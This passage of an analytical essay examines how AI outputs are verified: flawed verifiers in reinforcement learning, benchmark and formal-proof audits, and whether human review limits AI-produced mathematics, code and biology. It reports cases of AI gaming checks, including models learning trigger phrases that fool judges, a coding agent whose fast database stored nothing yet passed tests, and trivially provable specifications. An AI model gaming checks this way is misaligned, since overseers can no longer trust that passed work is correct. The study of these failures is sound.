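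independent votes. Nine judges are worth two votes if r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.3 votes. More elaborate ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between these judges and independent ones.

A verifier can also become less reliable as the generator improves. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, one judge caught most of a weak model's wrong answers but few of a strong model's. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers from both, J falls from 0.63 for the weak model to 0.12 for the strong one, and most of the learning signal disappears. They compared different generators, not one generator during training, so this doesn't show how fast a verifier would decline in a real run.

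More direct evidence comes from models trained with their own majority vote as the answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The reward kept rising over those steps because the model's answers matched each other more often, including when they were wrong.

### Better verifiers

Using a stronger judge is the simplest remedy, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that it can stop exploitation from growing. But it costs substantially more, because the judge has to read every answer in training.

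Developers can reduce the extra training time by using the judge only where a faster check is likely to fail. Gupta and Joshi report that sending a small judge only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. However, a more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better model. One verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

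Exact checks can also limit what a judge has to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that carry out tasks on a simulated phone, comparing verifiers on 450 attempts that people had already labelled. When a model judge worked alone, 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A combined verifier used exact rules for details such as contact identifiers and a judge only for flexible text, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. To use the combined verifier, people must write down the required actions for every task in advance.

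### Auditing some of the answers

Moya and colleagues proved that no analysis of the verifier's verdicts alone can reliably detect the errors it accepts. Suppose a model gives the same answers in two cases and the verifier accepts the same ones, but every accepted answer is right in the first case and some are wrong in the second. The training records are identical, so a program given only those records can't tell the cases apart. Detecting the errors requires independent information about which answers are right.

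They then tested audits on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They next audited accepted answers and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely, without slowing the rise in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

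Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is still a lot of work if people do it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced more than five million answers in training. If the verifier accepted half of them and people audited a quarter of those, they would have to check over 600,000 answers, which would take more than 50,000 hours at five minutes each. A smaller share might be enough, but Moya and colleagues didn't test one.

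Developers can instead use an expensive, accurate verifier for some steps and a cheap one for the rest. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier every ten steps was enough to fix most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger but also learned to solve the sums.

Which errors people look for also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that removed equally many errors. One stopped the verifier from accepting a wrong answer that it had accepted on every problem, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers that differed between problems. Accuracy was higher after the first repair than after the second, by 8 points with small training steps and by 38 points with larger ones. The verifier's own scores were above 97% in every case, so they wouldn't have shown which repair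 was better.

A check is easiest to audit before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each check preferred the worse of two. The check on the decision alone did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the check that rewarded extra features did so 21% of the time. They also recorded whether each check scored explanations too high or too low. Checks that scored too high did more than twice as much damage for the same amount of misranking. Together with a short trial run, these measurements largely predicted how training would fail. However, they require examples of known quality, which many tasks lack.

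### Correcting the reward or retraining the verifier

If we know the error rates, we can correct for random errors with

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With the earlier rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The verifier accepts right answers 80% of the time, so their rewards average exactly 1, while rewards for wrong answers average 0. In GRPO, the program has to apply the correction after comparing each reward with its group, because the comparison would otherwise cancel the correction out. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and erratic.

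A related method needs only the false negative rate, which developers can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 in one test with artificial formatting errors. With a real rule-based checker, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against errors that a model can trigger, and there is little reason to expect success, because the error rates change as the model learns to trigger the errors.

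Retraining the verifier alongside the generator is meant to deal with that change. DeepSeekMath-V2 and its verifier improved in turns, but the system's overall success doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. In a more direct test, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. In later training runs, false positives fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge recurred. But the researchers searched again and found new phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

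The verifier also needs new information each time. One method scores answers by the model's own confidence. The model began exploiting a fixed scorer after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed with the model lasted through a 150-step run, but it too collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

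## What a passed test or proof does not show

A check can run without error and still pass a wrong result, because somebody has to decide what it checks and can decide badly. A specification is a statement of what a correct result must satisfy, such as a theorem, a set of tests or a rubric.

Suppose a client wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does so for every possible input. If the client adds that the output must be as long as the input, a program that returns a zero for each number in the input meets both conditions. The specification describes sorting only once it also says that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

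Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people run together when they call a proof verified:

1. Does the proof establish the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement say what people meant?
3. Does the result matter?

A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement faithfully expresses the original informal question. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can check this, even in principle. To compare the two mechanically, somebody must first formalize the question, and then that version must also be checked for faithfulness. In their view, this cycle ends only when a person judges that a version is faithful.

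The argument shows that no formal proof can settle whether a statement is faithful, but not that the final judge has to be human, since a language model can also compare an informal question with a formal statement. Machines can catch some unfaithful statements too. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement that seemed faithful when translated back into English but had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. To catch such cases, the researchers now replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

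### A database that stored nothing

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed the tests, but it no longer stored any data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

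*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which Stoica wrote with colleagues, distinguishes two gaps that can cause such failures. A requirement gap exists when the written requirements omit or misstate something people want. A model gap exists when real use differs from the conditions assumed in the check. Lorica finds both in the database case. The requirements didn't include storing whatever values users supplied, and real users' values don't follow a convenient pattern.

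Random test values would have exposed this shortcut, but the agent could then have kept everything in temporary memory. That passes any test that doesn't crash the machine, and a requirement to "put and get values" doesn't cover crashes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) recommends hiding the tests from the agent that writes the program, so that it can't tailor the program to them. Hidden tests don't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down. For unwritten requirements, the paper relies on people approving the requirements and on evidence from the program in use.

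### Verified programs with little to prove

A formal proof covers every input that the specification allows, so a program can't pass by exploiting a pattern in the test data. But the proof may still establish very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studies programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can add a promise about a program's output, such as that the result is the largest number in a list, and Dafny tries to prove that the promise always holds. Without a promise, Dafny still checks other things, such as whether the program eventually stops.

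The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates the verified program into Python. Claude made ten attempts at each problem.

| Problem set | Attempts accepted by Dafny (%) | Accepted programs with any promise about the output (%) | Accepted programs whose promise refers to a separate specification (%) | Attempts that passed the tests (%) |
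|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 92.6 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 63.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2 | 10.9 | 2.3 | 55.2 |

Dafny accepted 9,731 programs on LiveCodeBench, but at least 40% of them failed the tests or didn't run. About nine in ten of the accepted programs had no specification of what their output should be.

Vempaty and colleagues emphasize the rates of 1.9% to 2.7%, but the middle column is a fairer measure, because a useful promise need not refer to a separate specification and a promise that does refer to one can still be empty. The low rates may also come from the prompt, whose example program contained no promise for the model to imitate. The experiment shows that "verified" can mean very little, but it did not test how well models write specifications when asked to.

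In the researchers' system, one model writes a specification, and the system rejects any program whose stated guarantees don't refer to it. The system fully verified 1,080 programs on one set of Rust problems and 1,545 on another, but 11.5% and 14.8% of them, respectively, failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain such failures. For example, if a specification requires only that the maximum of a list is not negative, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

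A further check on the second set ran each specification as a program to see whether it accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones, and compared its input conditions with the intended ones. Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 41% had specifications that passed this check. The other programs were correct as far as the tests could show, but their proofs didn't establish that they were correct.

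The formal version of a program can also differ from the program people run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that runs on several machines and keeps them in agreement using a published method called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading models in this benchmark scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but other researchers produced these figures.

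### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a complete proof in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements at 55.6 KB, about a quarter of one percent of that size. Lean checks the proofs, so an expert who wants to know what OpenAI proved has to read only the statements.

Lean removes a real source of doubt about whether a proof is correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recalls an earlier OpenAI exercise in which a proof seemed likely to be correct until experts criticized it. But the statements of the ten results are harder to read than their length suggests, because they introduce 218 definitions of their own. One cryptography statement has 40, including its own version of NP. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using definitions from Lean's shared library where they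 exist, since many people have already examined those. They don't say how many of the 218 had a suitable equivalent there.

A small difference in a definition or statement can change what a theorem means. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about how densely spheres can be packed. The intended statement used a single constant that works for every packing. The version in the project allowed a different constant for each packing. This is a weaker claim, just as "everybody has a mother" is weaker than "somebody is everybody's mother".

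One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, led to a dispute. The conjecture concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Within a day, a critique argued that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved, and Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly explained what the 223-line statement means.

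The objection looks weak even as they describe it. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way, so Lean has already checked that the groups have it. If the theorem differs from the conjecture, the difference must be in another definition. They point to one that considers only some of the possible spaces and say an expert should check whether this matters, but they don't claim it is wrong. OpenAI describes the work as "agent-reviewed" in its records, which suggests that a model reviewed it, although people may have read the statements without recording it.

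An earlier OpenAI result had a smoother reception. In May 2026 a model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, which they had checked themselves, and one of them, Timothy Gowers, said he would recommend the result to a leading journal. They judged its meaning and importance as well as its logic. Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes to this human reading. That is plausible, but two cases are too few to establish it, and the unit distance problem is also much easier to state than Connes's conjecture.

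A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. Lorica reports that researchers compared the two versions of an OpenAI proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one place the Lean version made a stronger assumption and therefore proved less. In another it used different reasoning, which doesn't undermine the theorem if Lean has proved the intended statement. The researchers concluded that the Lean code hadn't verified the written proof, not that the written proof was wrong.

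### What audits of benchmarks found

A benchmark needs a specification for every task. Some benchmarks compare answers with a key, others use a model judge with a rubric, and programming benchmarks usually run hidden tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a bug and the faulty code. The benchmark applies the model's fix, then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the same bug. If those tests pass, the fix counts as correct.

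*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which an AI's wrong fix passed the tests. The developers' fix raised an error when a point had a complex number as a coordinate. The AI's fix didn't, and no test covered that case.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports the search for wrong repairs mentioned at the start, which succeeded on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. With only one attempt per task, it succeeded on 18.4%. These rates measure how often a deliberate search can find a wrong repair that passes the tests, not how often ordinary submissions are wrong.

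*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives a better idea of ordinary submissions. It added tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. It also created plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed, about 20%.

Some of the rejected fixes may be correct, because a test can be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests before the main evaluation, found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' fix, and revised or removed them. OpenAI found similar faults in the original tests when it had experienced engineers review 138 tasks, with at least six reviews of each. Some tests required a particular implementation or something the bug description didn't mention. Missing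 tests inflate a model's score and overly strict ones lower it, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the score.

HumanEval's original tests were also too weak. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success. The largest drop was 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts. The programs in Vempaty and colleagues' first experiment scored 92.6% on the original tests and 77.4% once the extra tests were added. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

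Answer keys and judges also have faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Changing only how a grader finds the final answer in a reply can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria, 18 model judges had accuracies from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

Benchmarks for formal proofs can contain faulty problem statements even though Lean checks every solution. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) used programs to search for such faults in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 with machine-checkable evidence. Dividing 4,833 by the number of problems wouldn't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and many findings are only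 warnings.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Lean treats 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and division by zero as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. Other faults come from the translation. In one problem about the smallest period of a repeating pattern, the formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period, but its definition also counted 0 as a period. This made the assumptions impossible to satisfy, so a model could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

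Faulty statements can also hide a model's ability. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal statements differed for more than half of the 488 competition problems in miniF2F. In their test, a system had to translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean and prove it, and it got credit only if the proof matched the original problem. The best accuracy was 40% on the old version and 70% after they corrected the statements.

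Researchers have repaired several of these benchmarks. HumanEval+ adds tests to HumanEval, miniF2F-v2 corrects statements in miniF2F, and SWE-Bench Pro Verified is a repaired version of another set of software tasks. Repairs can be inexpensive: Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. The process had to check the new tests it produced, because 61.9% of those a model wrote were defective and rejected the reference fix. A repaired benchmark helps only if people use it, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that researchers often don't report which version of miniF2F they used.

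### The case for formal specifications

De Moura, the creator of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that specifications are worth the effort because they are easier to write than fast programs. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification. For sorting, it could try every order until it found one in which the numbers ascend. An AI would then write a fast program and prove that it always gives the same output as the slow one.

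This partly answers Wentworth's objection that stating formally what a client wants takes at least as much work as writing the code. It works where a simple version exists and people agree on what it should do, but some specifications are still hard to write. Tolmach and Klaus point out that the specification for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work.

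De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Claude converted it to Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data smaller than about a gigabyte. The theorem takes three lines to state. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents then repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, while Lean checked after each change that the same theorem still held. The new version compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, though some other libraries were faster.

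But the theorem would also hold for a pair of programs that return their input unchanged and compress nothing. The project guarded against this by running zlib's existing tests and measuring performance. It used the proof for the one property where a single failure would destroy someone's data, and ordinary tests for the rest.

People who had no part in writing a program can also inspect and reuse its specification. The Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026, takes only a few lines to state in Lean, because the shared library already defines the functions involved. Readers can concentrate on those lines and the definitions behind them, however long the proof is. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites several works on whether formal statements are faithful, as well as an independent audit of the proofs and statement in a Lean project with 175,187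 modules.

De Moura adds that trying to prove a specification exposes mistaken assumptions. In one case, researchers verifying a protocol called Rabia found that an earlier formal verification contained an inconsistency two other tools had missed. Lorica reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a few prompts to have Claude apply formal methods to one of the company's software kits, and got 16 proposed bug fixes. People can confirm each bug separately, so this work is useful even if the specification is incomplete.

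Some mistakes don't make a proof fail, however. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalize the false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

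Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified". A bug report is easy to confirm, but an error in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can undermine a proof. Experts came to trust the verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert because others reviewed them closely and built on them, yet both still had bugs. Few of the many AI-written proofs now appearing will get that much scrutiny. Keles wants developers to name the properties they have proved and list their assumptions.

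De Moura has a good answer about the prover. In Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, he explains that people need to trust only Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, and can recheck a proof with several independent programs. His answer about definitions, that anyone can examine a published specification, is weaker. OpenAI published the statements of all ten of its results, and that didn't settle the dispute over Connes's conjecture.

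Keles also argues that some software has no single standard of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, and says there is no formula for the seat. De Moura's proposed targets, such as cryptography, compression, data storage and compilers, are mostly like the engine, so the two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Developers of a shopping app could prove that it never charges a customer twice for one order, but not that customers will find it easy to use.

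## Whether checking has become the bottleneck

The fourth premise is that checking what people actually want remains scarce. If checking has become a bottleneck, we should see at least one of three things in fields where AI already produces a lot: finished work waiting for review, review taking a growing share of total time, or people using work that nobody has reviewed.

A growing share of time spent on review is the weakest of these signs, because the share can grow even if review gets no slower. Suppose a job takes ten hours to do and two to review, so review is a sixth of the total. If AI cuts the ten hours to one, review becomes two thirds of the total, but the whole job now takes three hours instead of twelve. Review still limits any further gain, because even if production took no time, the job would take two hours, which is only six times faster than the original twelve.

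A backlog can also be temporary. Suppose mathematicians can check 20 results a month and a company publishes 372 at once. The queue clears in about 19 months if nothing else arrives, but it grows if 30 more arrive every month. It could clear in weeks if AI learns to do the checking. Checking remains the bottleneck only if something stops it from speeding up along with production.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

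On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that a result took about three hours of computation on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

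None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean. Around 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. That leaves about 250 main theorems for Lean to confirm.

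Experts have been slow to work through the rest. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, reports a prediction that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the papers. Five weeks after the release, Xena reported that many papers had not yet undergone all the necessary tests.

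Some of those tests are easy. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell quickly whether a formal statement matches the written one, and Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. So part of the reason for the delay is that too few people are willing to do the work. In Signal Desk's summary, Buzzard described the choice as reading work that might be wrong, waiting for others to read it, or waiting for somebody to formalize it. If most people wait for others, little of the work gets checked.

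The manuscripts also depend on one another. OpenAI's 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a reader who checks only the 62 pages has checked one of three papers. If each paper had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

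Other results were taken up quickly. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Somebody outside OpenAI repeated the Lean check, so readers didn't have to get through all 199 pages before using the result, and a follow-up paper soon appeared.

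### A proof that five physicists held back

Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that later in October OpenAI began giving new results to expert "shepherds" before publishing them. One group, five physicists chaired by David Gross, reviewed a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. Physicists use the theory to describe forces between particles.

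On 5 November the physicists were still reviewing the proof, and mathematicians were pressing for its release. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the physicists hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 written pages would have to wait.

By 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues had reported on OpenAI's first submission in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). They explain that a computer checks whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard part was determining "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit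 earlier work.

In the same statement they released all the remaining material and marked it as unassessed. The work first waited for review and then came out without it, which fits two of the three signs of a bottleneck. But they released it because they believed the physics community, rather than the group applying the delay, should decide on such a policy, and not because review had become impossible. They still thought a short delay was valuable.

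The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took less time to check. An Anthropic mathematician announced the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that independent researchers and the Lean community had confirmed it by 4 December, although critics found the manuscript hurried and hard to follow. Everyone already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says, whereas for Yang–Mills theory experts had to decide what a successful construction must satisfy, which more computing power would not have settled.

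### Machines that check mathematics

The case against the fourth premise is that AI is speeding up checking as well as production. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that existed before AI wrote any proofs, because no researcher can personally verify every result. In 2013, for example, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument had problems, and with his repairs it grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a formal check confirmed the proof in November 2026.

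AI makes such checks cheaper because translating a proof into Lean is itself production. A model writes formal steps, Lean rejects the ones that fail, and the model tries again. A better generator can do this faster. The fourth premise depends on production getting cheaper while checking stays expensive, which looks wrong for mathematical correctness.

Progress has been fast. In May 2026 Meta published formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. In September Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI agents had written in 11 days, and experts accepted it. As Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes, this finished a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times faster, though the cost may have fallen by less.

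Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers during this work. All were minor and correctable, but other mathematicians had relied on those papers for years.

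Individual researchers can use the same tools. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI to check his own papers and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. If authors check their work before publishing it, the backlog of unchecked work will be much smaller.

AI can also check the answer keys that people write. The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would each take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, and Huxiu both report that the model did not change some answers that disagreed with the key. When the physicists rechecked their calculations, several found that they had made small mistakes.

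Writing the test took far more effort than answering it. Collecting the problems took about half a year. Raju explains in Kagan-Kans (2026), *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, that some contributors gave up a possible publication and others did a small research project just for the test. The model's answers to all 50 problems cost less than $150. Raju doesn't plan a second edition, because people can no longer easily write calculation problems that the best models fail.

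### What mathematicians still have to do

Some of the remaining work is temporary, such as finding a powerful enough computer, which anybody with enough money can buy. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

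People also have to read definitions. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines that define its terms, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition were wrong, the list of groups would probably be wrong too, and the theorem would be false. This is reasonable here, though some faulty statements are easier to prove than the right ones. At a minute per line, one expert could read all the lines in under 100 hours, so mathematicians could clear this backlog too.

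A correct formal proof may still be of little use. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already formalizing. That team found it easier to write its own code, with help from AI, than to clean up the company's. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that when nobody doubts a theorem, formalizing it is valuable for what mathematicians can then do with the code. They want well-organized libraries that both people and AI can build on. The episode shows that somebody must check whether code is well designed, though AI may improve at designing it.

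Computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think the whole approach is mistaken. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read it, criticize it and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this to OpenAI's release, which they call "industrial pollution". They argue that human attention is limited and that large numbers of unread proofs make the valuable ones harder to find.

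The first part of that argument has become less convincing. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came with a Lean proof, and Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that it is correct, although the written version is mostly incomprehensible. So mathematicians can believe a theorem without understanding its proof. The point about attention is stronger, because the number of mathematicians doesn't grow with the number of theorems.

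People can rely on Lean to know that a theorem is true, but they need to understand the proof if they want to use its ideas themselves. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood all 372 results would do many new things with them, some practical. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AI produces the formal proofs at Axiom, while human mathematicians still add the explanations that go to journals.

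So the lasting limit in mathematics is how much people can learn, and it matters only for the results that people want to learn.

### Forty-five times as much code

The amount of code AI writes has grown too fast for people to read all of it as they used to. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing, and less time writing code line by line.

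An engineer who spent 20 minutes a day reviewing code in 2024 would need 15 hours a day to review 45 times as much at the same speed. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be reading faster, skipping some of the new code or leaving more of the checking to machines.

This counts against the idea that human review sets a hard limit on output, because the company could not have increased its output so much if a person had to read every line carefully. But the figures don't show whether machine checks have replaced the human ones or whether more code goes unchecked. They also measure the amount of code, not its value, and a model can write long programs where short ones would do.

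The number of faults that reach users would help decide between the two. If faults per completed feature stay level while people read less, machine checks are probably filling the gap. Murray's description of companies shipping code even when reviewers fall behind points the other way, but it isn't a measurement. Machine checks can also miss faults, as SWE-ABS found when its stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the AI fixes that had passed the original tests.

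AI reviewers find real faults, as Claude did in Anthropic's own software kit, and engineers can usually confirm a reported bug quickly. Engineers may therefore need to read code line by line only for a while. Deciding whether a feature does what customers need will probably remain their job for longer, because they may first have to ask the customers.

### Results that have to wait for a laboratory

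Biology gives a clearer example of a check that computers can't do alone. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly what one person works in ten years. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that in early October nobody yet knew what the system did.

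To find out, biologists have to make the enzymes and test them. More agents could suggest better experiments, but they can't make cells grow faster. This case shows that a search can finish in a day and leave a question that searching the same databases again probably won't answer. A few weeks is a short wait in biology, so laboratory work may not delay this discovery for long. But if AI produces hundreds of such candidates, laboratories will have to choose which ones to test.

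People also had to ask whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). A public database can't settle this question, because the evidence is in private records. The physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof also had to check who deserved credit, which Lean doesn't do.

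Some theories can't be tested with current technology. Huxiu points out that observing the quantum effects of gravity would take machines far beyond what exists today. AI can write theories of quantum gravity that are free of contradictions, but nobody can yet check whether they describe the world. This inability to test is likely to last, and it also applies to theories written by people.

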